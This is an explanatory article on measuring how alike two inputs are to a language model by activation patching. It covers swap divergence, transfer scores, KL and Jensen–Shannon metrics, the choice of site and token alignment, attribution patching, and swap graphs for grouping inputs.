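# Measuring behavioural similarity between inputs by intervening on model activations

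## Four ways in which two inputs can be similar to a model

A language model takes a text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. Researchers often want to know whether a model treats two texts alike, such as two wordings of the same request or two uses of a word in different senses. They can compare the texts themselves, the numbers the model computes internally, or its outputs. They can also intervene by copying part of the model's internal state from its run on one text into its run on the other, letting the model finish, and measuring how much the output changes. If the output does not change, the copied state had the same effect on it as the state it replaced, at least at that place in the network and for that pair of texts.

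These comparisons can disagree about the same two texts, and the reasons lie in how a model arrives at its output.

### How a transformer predicts the next token

The models are transformers, neural networks that consist mainly of a stack of similar layers. A forward pass runs a text through the stack once. It starts by splitting the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Different models split text differently. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026).

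Each token has a position in the sequence, and at each position the model keeps a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. This running vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel between layers. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear projection and adds its result back in. If $h_{l,t}$ stands for the stream after layer $l$ at position $t$, then

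$$h_{l,t} = h_{l-1,t} + a_{l,t} + m_{l,t}$$

where $a$ is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and $m$ that of its multilayer perceptron, a small network that works on each position separately. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. Any intermediate value in this process counts as an activation, whether it is the stream at one layer and position or the output of a single head.

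Attention heads carry information between positions. For each position, a head assigns weights to the positions available to it, takes a projection of the stream at each of them, and adds the weighted sum to the stream at the current position. The heads in a layer work in parallel. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for such experiments, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. In models that generate text, a position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so two texts that begin with the same words produce identical activations up to the first word that differs.

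After the last layer $L$, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the stream at a position into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores $z$ into probabilities:

$$z = W_U\, h_{L,t} \qquad P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The result is the next-token distribution. The model computes one at every position, and the one at the last position determines how the text continues. Most models also rescale the vectors before each step, which the formulas leave out.

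### Activation patching

Activation patching overwrites activations in one run of a model with activations stored from another. The donor is the input that supplies the stored activations, the recipient is the input whose run the experimenter alters, and the site is where in the model the activations are overwritten. Suppose the donor is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a competent model continues with "Paris", and the recipient is "The Colosseum is in", which it continues with "Rome". The experiment takes three runs.

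1. In the donor run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in". The experimenter stores the activation at the chosen site, say the residual stream at layer 20 on the last token of the landmark's name.
2. In the recipient run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" without interference. This gives the normal output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" again, but at layer 20 the experimenter replaces the stream on the last token of "Colosseum" with the stored vector. The remaining layers compute as usual from the altered state.

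Lincroft and colleagues show a swap of this kind with a slightly longer recipient, "The Colosseum is in the city of". They copied the layer-20 state at "Tower" into the same layer of the recipient's run. Replacing this one vector was enough to change the prediction from "Rome" to "Paris", with the rest of the prompt unchanged. If the prediction had stayed "Rome", the information that separates the two prompts would have reached the output by another route.

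A site can be as coarse as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, or as fine as the output of one head or one neuron. A swap after the last layer, at the last position, produces exactly the donor's output whatever the two inputs are, because only the unembedding follows. The same swap at an earlier position doesn't change the final prediction, because no attention head remains to carry the difference forward. The architecture guarantees the results at these extremes, so experimenters learn more from the sites between them.

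The donor determines what a swap can test. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the Colosseum prompt. The donor "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language and the kind of fact. The Italian donor "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes the language but may not change how the model recalls the fact. A pair of prompts that ask for the Colosseum's city and its country changes the attribute. Each swap can reveal only the parts of the model that respond to the difference between donor and recipient. A component that handles both prompts the same way will look irrelevant, even if the model could not answer without it.

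Patching came into language-model research around 2020 from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that separates a treatment's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) kept the prompt "The nurse said that" and set neurons to the values they take when "man" replaces "nurse". Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) defined the same operation in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* and called it an "interchange intervention". They ran about seven million swaps, one for every pair of examples in their dataset, at one site in BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words.

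### Text, activations, outputs and interchangeability

Text similarity depends only on the inputs, not on how the model under study processes them. Two texts may share most of their words, or they may share a meaning in different words. Human judges can rate similarity of meaning, and search systems estimate it with text embeddings.

Activation similarity compares the vectors that the model computes for the two inputs at a given layer and position. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

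$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Many researchers report the cosine distance, $1-\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})$, which runs from 0 to 2. Cosine distance ignores length, so it is 0 between (1, 0) and (10, 0), whereas their Euclidean (straight-line) distance is 9. Cosine and Euclidean distance both measure activation distance without any intervention.

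Output agreement is a matter of what the model predicts. A crude test is whether the most likely next token is the same, and "The Louvre is in" and "The Eiffel Tower is in" would pass it. A finer test compares the whole next-token distributions, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\ln\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of each token's probability in $P$ to its probability in $Q$, with each token weighted by its probability in $P$. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It has no upper limit and is infinite if a token has zero probability in $Q$ but not in $P$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

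The KL divergence is not symmetric. In an example that Vig and colleagues work through, the model gives "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that", but 31.5% and 2.4% after "The man said that". If one keeps only these two pronouns and rescales each pair to sum to one, the distributions are about (0.12, 0.88) for the nurse and (0.93, 0.07) for the man. The divergence is then 1.96 nats with the nurse's distribution as $P$ and 1.71 nats with the man's. The Jensen–Shannon divergence removes the asymmetry by comparing each distribution with the average of the two:

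$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

It is always finite and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. For the two pronoun distributions it comes to 0.38.

Of the four kinds of similarity, only interchangeability requires patching. Two inputs are interchangeable at a site if the activation from one can replace the activation from the other without changing the output. In practice this is a matter of degree, scored by how much the output changes. *Input swap graphs* (Variengien, 2023) uses such swaps to work out what a model component encodes, after first considering them in simple programs, where the contents of each site are known.

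Interchangeability and output agreement are different properties, and neither implies the other. Suppose a program stores a number *a* at one site and *b* at another, then returns their sum. The inputs (3, 7) and (6, 4) both give 10, but copying *a* from the second run into the first gives 13. The inputs (3, 7) and (3, 1) give different sums, but they have the same *a*, so swapping it between runs changes neither output. A claim that two inputs are interchangeable is therefore incomplete unless it names the site.

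Two inputs can also be interchangeable in only one direction. In Variengien's example, a program multiplies *a* by *b*. If the recipient has *a* = 0, the program returns zero whatever *b* the donor supplies, but copying the recipient's *b* into the donor may well change the donor's result. Heimersheim and Nanda likewise warn that the two directions of patching are not symmetric. The output can also stay the same by coincidence, because a later step may discard the difference between two states that represented different things. An unchanged output is better evidence of a shared role when the experimenter compares full distributions than when the output can take only a few values.

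### One word in two senses

"The dark cloud" and "The data cloud" begin two of the sentences that Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) used to study ambiguous words in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*. One sentence goes on to mention heavy rain and the other stored photos. The two phrases are similar in wording, since they share two of their three words, but very different in meaning.

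Whether the activations at "cloud" count as similar depends on the layer and the measure. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' contextual word vectors cluster first by word and then by sense, which would put the two uses of "cloud" close together. Scott and colleagues measured cosine distance at each layer of three models, ranging in size from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-32B. Across their word pairs, the two senses were furthest apart in the middle layers and moved partly back together in the late ones. But the KL divergence between the next-token distributions was largest in the final layers. When the researchers swapped late-layer states between contexts, the output changed to fit the context the inserted state came from. So two uses of a word may have fairly similar late-layer activations by cosine even when the model predicts different continuations for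 them and one state cannot replace the other without changing the output.

Some of this disagreement comes from the design. Scott and colleagues kept only pairs whose predictions already differed, with a KL divergence above 0.5 for the layer-by-layer measurements and above 1.0 for the swaps, so the outputs were bound to disagree. A swap in the very last layers also necessarily transfers the donor's prediction if the prediction is read at the same position. The more informative part of the result is that the vectors move closer together while the predictions separate, which the design does not force.

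Word order matters in such pairs too. Scott and colleagues give "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing" as an example of sentences they built for swapping. The two are identical until the last word, so a model that draws only on earlier positions computes exactly the same state at "bank" in both. Swapping that state cannot change the output, whether or not the model separates the two senses. For this pair, the swap has to be at the final word. "The dark cloud" and "The data cloud" avoid the problem because the word that determines the sense comes before "cloud".

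### Two inputs or two models

Comparing two inputs in one model differs from comparing two models because the same weights process both inputs, so a vector stored in one run can be used in the other without translation. This is not guaranteed between models. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating a model's whole residual stream, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, would not change the model's behaviour. Two models could therefore give identical outputs for every text but hold the same information in different coordinates. A vector copied directly from one to the other would then be meaningless without a mapping between them.

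## How a swap becomes a similarity score

A swap produces a new next-token distribution, which an experimenter can compare with the model's normal output on either input. Here $P_x$ is the normal output on the recipient $x$, $P_y$ is the normal output on the donor $y$, and $P^{C}_{x\leftarrow y}$ is the output on $x$ when the activation at site $C$ is replaced with its value on $y$.

### Swap divergence and transfer score

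The swap divergence is the KL divergence from the recipient's normal output to its patched output:

$$D_C(x\leftarrow y) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_x \,\|\, P^{C}_{x\leftarrow y}\right)$$

The divergence between the original and patched outputs measures how much the swap changes what the model predicts for $x$, and it is zero if the swap changes nothing. *Input swap graphs* converts these divergences into similarities, where high means alike, using a Gaussian kernel whose width is the 25th percentile of all divergences in the dataset. The same pair of inputs would therefore have a different similarity in a dataset where most swaps changed the predictions more.

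The transfer score compares the patched output with the donor's:

$$T_C(x\leftarrow y) = 1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_y \,\|\, P^{C}_{x\leftarrow y}\right)}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_y \,\|\, P_x\right)}$$

The denominator is the gap between the two normal outputs, and the numerator is the gap between the patched output and the donor's. The score is 1 if the patched output equals the donor's, 0 if it is as far from the donor's as before the swap, and negative, with no lower limit, if the swap has moved it further from the donor's.

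Suppose that the vocabulary has three tokens, the recipient's output is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the donor's is (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), and the patched output is (0.6, 0.25, 0.15). The swap divergence is

$$0.7\ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.6} + 0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.25} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.15} \approx 0.108 - 0.045 - 0.041 \approx 0.023 \text{ nats}$$

The gap before the swap is 1.17 nats. After the swap, the divergence from the donor's output to the patched one is 0.85 nats, so the transfer score is 1 − 0.85/1.17, or about 0.27. The swap barely changed the recipient's output, but it closed about a quarter of the gap to the donor's.

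Now suppose the patched output is (0.2, 0.75, 0.05). The swap divergence is 0.68 nats, thirty times as large, and the transfer score is −0.30. This swap has changed the recipient's output a great deal without bringing it any closer to the donor's, because most of the probability has gone to a token that neither input favoured.

Real models produce such results. *Look Before You Leap* (2023) describes swapping the residual stream at the last position between prompts that each contain a context and a question about it. In Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, swaps before layer 13 left the recipient's answer unchanged, and swaps after layer 27 produced the donor's answer with a probability above 80%. At intermediate layers, the model answered the donor's question from the recipient's context. For example, if the answer to the donor's question is a city and the answer to the recipient's is a name,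 the patched model gives the city in the recipient's story. Neither normal run produces that answer, so the swap divergence would be large and the transfer score low, even though the swap transferred the question almost perfectly.

Several research groups have used the transfer score or something close to it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) defines a patching effect as the gap before the swap minus the gap after it. This is 0.31 nats in the first example, and dividing it by the original gap gives the transfer score. *Invariant Atoms* (Ahtesham and Zhong, 2026) uses the ratio itself, with the KL divergence taken over the top 100 logits only. Its interventions added or removed the part of the difference between two inputs that a set of learned directions could reproduce, rather than replacing the whole state at the final token. Median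 scores across seven models ranged from 0.07 to 0.29 for removal and from 0.08 to 0.28 for addition, so the interventions typically closed less than a third of the gap.

The transfer score is undefined when two inputs have the same normal output, because its denominator, the gap between those outputs, is zero. When the outputs are nearly the same, a tiny change can produce a very large positive or negative score. Ahtesham and Zhong report medians and note that the scores for one model, Falcon3, had especially heavy tails. Only the swap divergence works for pairs with matching outputs, which are among the most interesting for studying internal similarity because the model may have reached the same prediction in two ways.

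Reporting both numbers guards against mistaking a disruption for a transfer. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a similar rule for steering, in which experimenters amplify or suppress internal features instead of copying states. An intervention that produces the intended answer counts as a success only if the KL divergence from the baseline output is below 12.

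### Why the swap divergence is not a distance

A mathematical distance is zero from any point to itself, positive between different points, and the same in both directions. It also obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that going from $x$ to $z$ directly is never longer than going through $y$. The swap divergence meets only the first of these requirements. It is zero from an input to itself because copying the input's own activations back into its run leaves the output unchanged, apart from rounding.

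Two different inputs can also have a distance of zero. In an example from *Input swap graphs*, a program adds two numbers, stores the sum, and returns only whether it is odd or even. Any two inputs whose sums have the same parity are interchangeable at the site that stores the sum, even if the sums are 4 and 40. Clustering methods and visualisations that treat inputs at distance zero as identical would merge these two inputs.

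The swap divergence is asymmetric because KL divergence is asymmetric and because the direction of the swap matters. For example, a program that returns the remainder of $a$ divided by $b$ returns 2 both for $a$ = 7 and $b$ = 5 and for $a$ = 12 and $b$ = 10. Replacing $a$ in the first run with 12 leaves the result at 2, but replacing $a$ in the second run with 7 changes the result to 7. Some other values of $a$ would change the result in either run, so removing inputs on which the site has no effect would not restore symmetry.

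Heimersheim and Nanda give a case closer to real networks, in which a model answers correctly only if components A and B both carry the right value. One input supplies both values (the good run) and the other supplies neither (the bad run). Copying A alone from the good run into the bad one has no effect, because B is still wrong. Copying A from the bad run into the good one makes the answer wrong. If either component alone is enough for a correct answer, the pattern reverses.

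The triangle inequality fails even when two of the three divergences are exactly zero. Take a program that multiplies $a$ by $b$, and swap $a$ between these inputs:

- $x$ has $a$ = 2 and $b$ = 3.
- $y$ has $a$ = 2 and $b$ = 0.
- $z$ has $a$ = 5 and $b$ = 1.

Copying $a$ from $y$ into $x$ doesn't change the result because the two values are equal. Copying it from $z$ into $y$ doesn't either, because in $y$ it is multiplied by zero. But copying it from $z$ into $x$ changes the result from 6 to 15. A chain of interchangeable pairs therefore doesn't show that the inputs at its ends are interchangeable.

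An experimenter who needs a symmetric score has several options, and they discard different information. The Jensen–Shannon divergence removes the dependence on the order of the two distributions, but not the dependence on which input is the donor. Its square root is a true distance between distributions, yet the multiplication example would still break the triangle inequality, because the three swaps take place in different surroundings. The other options combine the two directions of swapping:

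$$S_{\text{mean}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[D_C(x\leftarrow y) + D_C(y\leftarrow x)\right] \qquad S_{\max} = \max\left[D_C(x\leftarrow y),\, D_C(y\leftarrow x)\right]$$

The mean of the divergences from the two swap directions is 1 both for a pair with divergences of 1 and 1 and for a pair with 0 and 2. The maximum distinguishes these pairs and fits the ordinary sense of "interchangeable", since it is small only if each state can replace the other. The minimum is small if the divergence in either direction is small, so an input whose output does not depend on the site will appear similar to every other input. Keeping both divergences is safer than combining them, because the asymmetry may indicate an AND-like or OR-like structure.

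### Swaps with a guaranteed result

Some swaps contain no information beyond the two normal outputs. Let $H_l$ stand for the residual stream at all positions after layer $l$. In a standard transformer, the next layer computes its result from $H_l$ alone:

$$H_{l+1} = F_{l+1}(H_l)$$

The original tokens enter only at the bottom of the stack. Suppose that two inputs have the same number of tokens, and that the experimenter replaces the recipient's $H_l$ at every position with the donor's. The next layer then receives exactly what it received in the donor run, so $H_{l+1}$ is the donor's too. The same argument applies to each later layer up to the last, and the unembedding produces $P_y$. For every pair and every layer,

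$$D_C(x\leftarrow y) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_x\,\|\,P_y) \qquad T_C(x\leftarrow y) = 1$$

The transfer score is then 1 for any two inputs with different outputs, regardless of what the inputs have in common, and the swap divergence only compares outputs.

*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) confirms this experimentally. The donor was "What is the capital of Australia?" and the recipient was "What language is spoken in France?". Replacing the recipient's residual stream with the donor's gave a KL divergence from the donor's output of exactly zero at each of the 30 layers of SmolLM2-135M and the 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the patched SmolLM2 answered "Canberra". Because the architecture alone guarantees this result, it is a good check that the patching code works but does not show that the model represents the two questions in any particular way.

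Swapping only the final position after the last layer is a narrower case, and it also always produces the donor's output.

Swapping only some of a model's activations can also guarantee the donor's output. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) considers two prompts that differ at only a few positions. Attention heads use two vectors from each position: a key, which determines how much weight the position receives, and a value, which supplies the content. If the experimenter replaces the keys and values at the differing positions with the donor's in every layer, the residual streams at all other positions match the donor run throughout, and the model produces the donor's output. The proof goes layer by layer. The other positions start with the same tokens in both prompts. If their residual streams match the donor run before a layer, they receive the donor's keys and values from every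 position, so they still match after the layer. This holds even for a transformer with random weights.

In all these cases, the copied states block every path from the tokens that differ to the output. A score is informative only if some path stays open, so that the model has to combine the donor's state with material from the recipient. The same source lists swaps that meet this condition, such as swapping keys and values in a limited band of layers, or swapping values without keys.

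### Choosing the site and aligning the tokens

For the residual stream, the usual partial site is one position at one layer, and its score tends to depend strongly on the layer. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) describes an experiment in which the prompt forbids the model to use a certain word, and the swap replaces the final-position state with the one from a run without that instruction. In layers 0 to 17, the swap changed the word's probability by less than 0.01. Those layers may well process the instruction, but later layers can still read it from other positions, so a low swap divergence at an early layer is weak evidence that two inputs are alike. At layer 27, the swap raised the probability by 0.38 when the model had obeyed. When the model had disobeyed, the swap lowered the probability, by up to 0.15 at layer 24. These changes would partly cancel in a signed average, but the swap divergence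 counts changes in either direction.

A site may also consist of all tokens with one role. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) reports such swaps on prompts that pair names with descriptions, where replacing the names had reduced the model's accuracy from 90.3% to 26.6%. Copying back the original states of the name tokens restored 0.93 of the lost preference for the correct description at layer 12 and 0.90 at layer 15, but only 0.56 at layer 16, 0.17 at layer 20 and zero at layer 24. Copying the states of the description tokens restored almost nothing at any layer. Copying names, descriptions and the prompt's markers together restored at least 0.86 at every layer. The information had evidently left the name tokens by layer 24 and was available at the markers. Two inputs could therefore be interchangeable at the name tokens in late layers only because the model no longer uses the states there.

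Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with coarse sites such as the residual stream and moving to finer ones. The finest they describe is a single path, where one chosen later component receives the donor's value and all others still receive the recipient's. Smaller sites give more specific results but also more scores, some of which will be high or low by chance. To address this, *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, tested all 1,152 attention heads one at a time on a set of discovery pairs, then ran the chosen heads once on held-out pairs.

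Every swap also needs a rule for matching donor positions to recipient positions. The simplest approach is to use inputs of equal length that differ in only a few tokens, as Zhang and Nanda did when they replaced key words with related ones of the same token length. In the VLM experiments, each state likewise came from the same position in the donor's run. Matching positions matters most for queries and keys after the model has added positional information to them, since a swap between different positions would transfer that information too. Requiring equal lengths limits the choice of inputs. In the *Deneb-Vritra* experiments, the name swaps covered only options whose names had the same token length in both runs.

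Paraphrases rarely line up so neatly. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes an alignment for prompts with a fixed template but different numbers of tokens. The researchers matched structural markers such as "SITUATION" and "TASK", then interpolated between them. If a stretch between two markers runs from $a$ to $b$ in the donor and from $a'$ to $b'$ in the recipient, position $p$ maps to about

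$$p' = a' + \frac{p-a}{b-a}\,(b'-a')$$

Position 12 in a stretch from 10 to 14 would map to position 14 in a stretch from 10 to 18. The tokens at matched positions may not mean the same thing, and some recipient positions have no match. For the residual stream, the researchers avoided both problems by patching only the last token before the model's choice.

For free text, the best option is often to swap states at a single comparable position. The final token works because it always exists and is where the model makes its next prediction. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) matches positions less strictly. The donor state can come from any position in a long worked solution, but it always replaces the final-token state of a prompt that asks for a direct answer. This design is suitable for finding where useful information lies, but less so as a similarity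 score, because the two states had different roles in their own runs.

### Full distribution or logit difference

Many patching experiments track two tokens instead of the whole vocabulary. The logit difference is the logit of the donor's answer minus that of the recipient's answer. Zhang and Nanda divide its change by the original gap:

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_x}{LD_y - LD_x}$$

Like the transfer score, the result is usually between 0 (no change) and 1 (the donor's value). In the three-token example, the third token is the donor's answer and the first is the recipient's. The table adds a swap that flattens the output completely.

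| Patched output | Swap divergence (nats) | Transfer score | Normalised logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.25, 0.15) | 0.023 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| (0.2, 0.75, 0.05) | 0.68 | −0.30 | 0.14 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The logit difference is the same for the first two outputs because the third token has a quarter of the first token's probability in both. It doesn't depend on the second token, which has most of the probability in one output but not in the other. Leaving out other tokens gives a cleaner result if the researcher only wants to know how the model chooses between "Mary" and "John", but it is a serious omission if the claim is that the model treats two inputs alike.

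The last row shows a weakness that the logit difference and the transfer score share. A flat output contains nothing specific to the donor, but it is much closer to the donor's output than the recipient's confident wrong answer was. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that merely damages the model can improve the logit difference in this way, and recommend checking each answer's logit. The transfer score is even more misleading in this example. An experimenter needs to know what a random or unrelated donor would score before calling 0.75 a transfer.

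Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference when metrics disagree. Components add their results to the residual stream, so their effects on logits are roughly additive. Their effects on probabilities are not, because the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy and rank are cruder still, since they reflect only changes that cross a threshold. But Heimersheim and Nanda mainly want to locate the parts of a model that perform a known task. They consider KL divergence a good choice for comparing full outputs, which is the aim of a similarity score.

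The choice of metric affects the results. Zhang and Nanda patched the attention heads of GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the model should predict "Mary". Earlier work had found two heads that reduce the probability of the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda altered the sentences by replacing words, they detected both heads with either logit difference or KL divergence, but only one with probability.

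KL divergence also works when there is no correct answer to track. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a 781-million-parameter model with four parallel residual streams. The model answered only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts correctly, so they measured swaps by the KL divergence between the original and patched distributions. In a related experiment, they set two streams to zero, restored one of them, and scored the recovery as one minus a ratio of KL divergences. This score has the same form as the transfer score, but uses the model's own undamaged output in place of the donor's.

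Using the full distribution can make the KL divergence infinite, because computers round very small softmax probabilities to zero. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports this problem in Pythia-160M, even with double-precision numbers. Computing log-probabilities directly from the logits avoids it. Restricting the sum to the top 100 tokens, as Ahtesham and Zhong did, also avoids most of it but leaves out changes among rare tokens.

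The order of the arguments matters here too. The swap divergence weights each token by its probability before the swap, so it is fairly insensitive to tokens that become likely only after the swap. If a swap raises one token from 0.1% to 5% and scales the others down in proportion, the swap divergence is 0.046 nats. With the arguments reversed, it would be 0.148 nats.

### One token or a whole continuation

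The next token can be a poor indicator of what the model would write later. For example, "The" may be likely after a full stop regardless of what the preceding sentence was about. Two inputs can therefore have a small swap divergence even when the swap would change the topic of the next paragraph.

One remedy is to let the patched model generate a full response. In the experiments on worked solutions, the researchers overwrote the state once, while the model processed the prompt, and then let the model write. Free generation is natural but noisy, because one different word early on can make two responses diverge.

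A more controlled method is to fix the continuation and compare the predictions at each of its tokens. The KL divergence between two distributions over continuations of $m$ tokens splits into a sum:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P(t_{1:m})\,\|\,Q(t_{1:m})\right) = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}_{t_{<i}\sim P}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P(\cdot\mid t_{<i})\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid t_{<i})\right)\right]$$

Here $P$ is the normal model and $Q$ is the patched one. The experimenter samples continuations from the normal run, feeds them to both versions, and adds up the per-token divergences. Dividing by $m$ makes continuations of different lengths comparable. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) takes the same kind of average over a chosen set of output positions, but uses it to compare a fine-tuned model with weakened versions of itself. Choosing the positions keeps routine tokens from diluting the score.

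### The cost of comparing every pair

Comparing 100 inputs at one site starts with 100 normal runs, which supply both the outputs and the stored activations. Each input then receives the state of each of the other 99, which takes 9,900 patched runs. With 200 inputs, it takes 39,800. *Input swap graphs* puts the practical size at around a hundred inputs. Each further site needs its own set of swaps, so covering the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small separately with 100 inputs would take about 1.4 million patched runs.

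Attribution patching replaces most of these runs with an estimate. It multiplies the difference between the donor's and the recipient's activations by the gradient of the chosen metric $\mathcal{L}$, which gives the metric's rate of change as the activation $h$ changes:

$$\hat{I} = (h_y - h_x)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h}\bigg|_{h = h_x}$$

According to *AtP* (2024), two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of a swap at every site for a given pair. For a logit difference between two fixed tokens, the gradient depends only on the recipient, so 100 backward passes would cover all 9,900 swaps.

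This first-order shortcut does not work for the swap divergence. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the patched activation equals the recipient's own, so the gradient there is zero and the estimate is zero for every donor. A first-order estimate is possible for the divergence from the donor's output, which appears in the transfer score, but that gradient differs from donor to donor.

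The estimates can also be inaccurate where they apply. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared them with real patching effects on the connections between model components and found an $R^2$ of only 0.27. The fitted slope of 0.531 suggested that attribution patching overstated the effects by about a factor of two. Attribution patching is better suited to choosing which swaps to run than to serving as a substitute for running them.

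### Similarity measures without swaps

Two other measures start from the model's behaviour but leave its activations alone. The simpler one extends output comparison from the next token to longer continuations. Liu, Trager and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, represent a text by how likely the model finds each possible continuation of it. For texts $u$ and $v$, they sample $n$ continuations from each and score all of them after both texts:

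$$d(u,v) \approx \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{t\,\in\,T_u\sqcup T_v}\left|\log M_u(t) - \log M_v(t)\right|$$

$M_u(t)$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in $t$ when $t$ follows $u$. The distance is symmetric, apart from sampling variation, because it uses the same continuations for both texts. The researchers used 20 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each text.

They tested the distance against human ratings of sentence similarity on seven datasets. With Falcon-7B, the average rank correlation was 65.7, where 100 is perfect agreement. Comparing only the next-token distributions gave 22.4, though part of that gap may arise because this baseline used cosine similarity rather than a difference of log-probabilities. Still, GPT-2 reached 49.3 with continuations, well above Falcon-7B's next-token score. Embedding models trained for the task did better, scoring up to 76.3.

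The method doesn't require aligned tokens or a choice of site, so it can compare a sentence with a paragraph. For the same reason, it cannot distinguish two inputs that lead to the same text through different internal computations. Using it for search also takes a lot of compute, because every new query needs its own continuations.

Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, object to output comparison on exactly this ground: a network can produce the same output for different reasons. They define similarity through training instead. If a small change to the network's parameters $\theta$ moves its output for $x$, how far does the same change move its output for $x'$? For a network with a single number $f_\theta$ as output, the ratio of the two movements is

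$$k^{N}(x,x') = \frac{\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x')}{\|\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)\|^2}$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)$ lists how strongly each parameter affects the output for $x$. The measure that compares these gradients is asymmetric, like the swap divergence. If the gradients are (2, 0) for $x$ and (1, 1) for $x'$, the measure is 0.5 in one direction and 1 in the other. But it has a natural symmetric version, the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 0.71 in this example.

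The gradients reflect internal processing because each entry combines an activation with its effect on the output. Charpiat and colleagues prove that, in a network that uses each parameter only once, two inputs with identical gradients also have identical values for every activation that can affect the output. A zero swap divergence gives no comparable guarantee, as the parity example shows.

Transformers do not satisfy the condition, because they apply the same weights at every position. The gradient then adds up contributions from all positions, and different activations can give the same total. The measure also becomes unwieldy with many outputs, because comparing two inputs gives a $d \times d$ matrix for $d$ outputs, and a language model has tens of thousands of possible next tokens. Charpiat and colleagues developed the measure for a network that aligns satellite images with maps. For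 classification with many classes, they suggest reducing the problem to a choice between two. For a language model, that would mean returning to something like a logit difference.

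## Grouping inputs by which swaps leave the output unchanged

A swap divergence describes one pair of inputs at one site. To work out what the site contributes, a researcher needs to know which groups of inputs are interchangeable there. If, at some attention head, all the sentences that should continue with "Mary" are interchangeable with one another but not with those that should continue with "John", the head probably passes on the name. *Input swap graphs* (Alexandre Variengien, May 2023) describes a way to find such groups without first guessing what the head does.

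### Building a swap graph

A swap graph covers one component, such as the output of a single head, and one set of inputs. Building and reading it takes four steps:

1. For every ordered pair of inputs, copy the component's activation from the donor's run into the recipient's run and record the swap divergence.
2. Convert each divergence into a similarity.
3. Treat the inputs as nodes in a network, with the similarities as the strengths of the connections. Look for communities, which are groups of nodes with strong connections to one another and weak ones to the rest.
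4. Look for a feature of the text that stays the same within each community and differs between communities.

The second step uses the Gaussian kernel, whose width $\sigma$ is the 25th percentile of all the divergences:

$$w(x\leftarrow y) = \exp\left(-\frac{D_C(x\leftarrow y)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

If the width $\sigma$ is 0.05 nats, a swap with a divergence of 0.01 gets a weight of 0.98, one with 0.05 gets 0.61, and one with 0.2 gets 0.0003. About a quarter of the swaps therefore get a weight of at least 0.61 at any component, even one that barely affects the output. The graph shows which inputs are more alike than others, but measuring how alike they are requires the raw divergences. Variengien calls the width somewhat arbitrary and reports that the structure of the graphs did not depend heavily on it.

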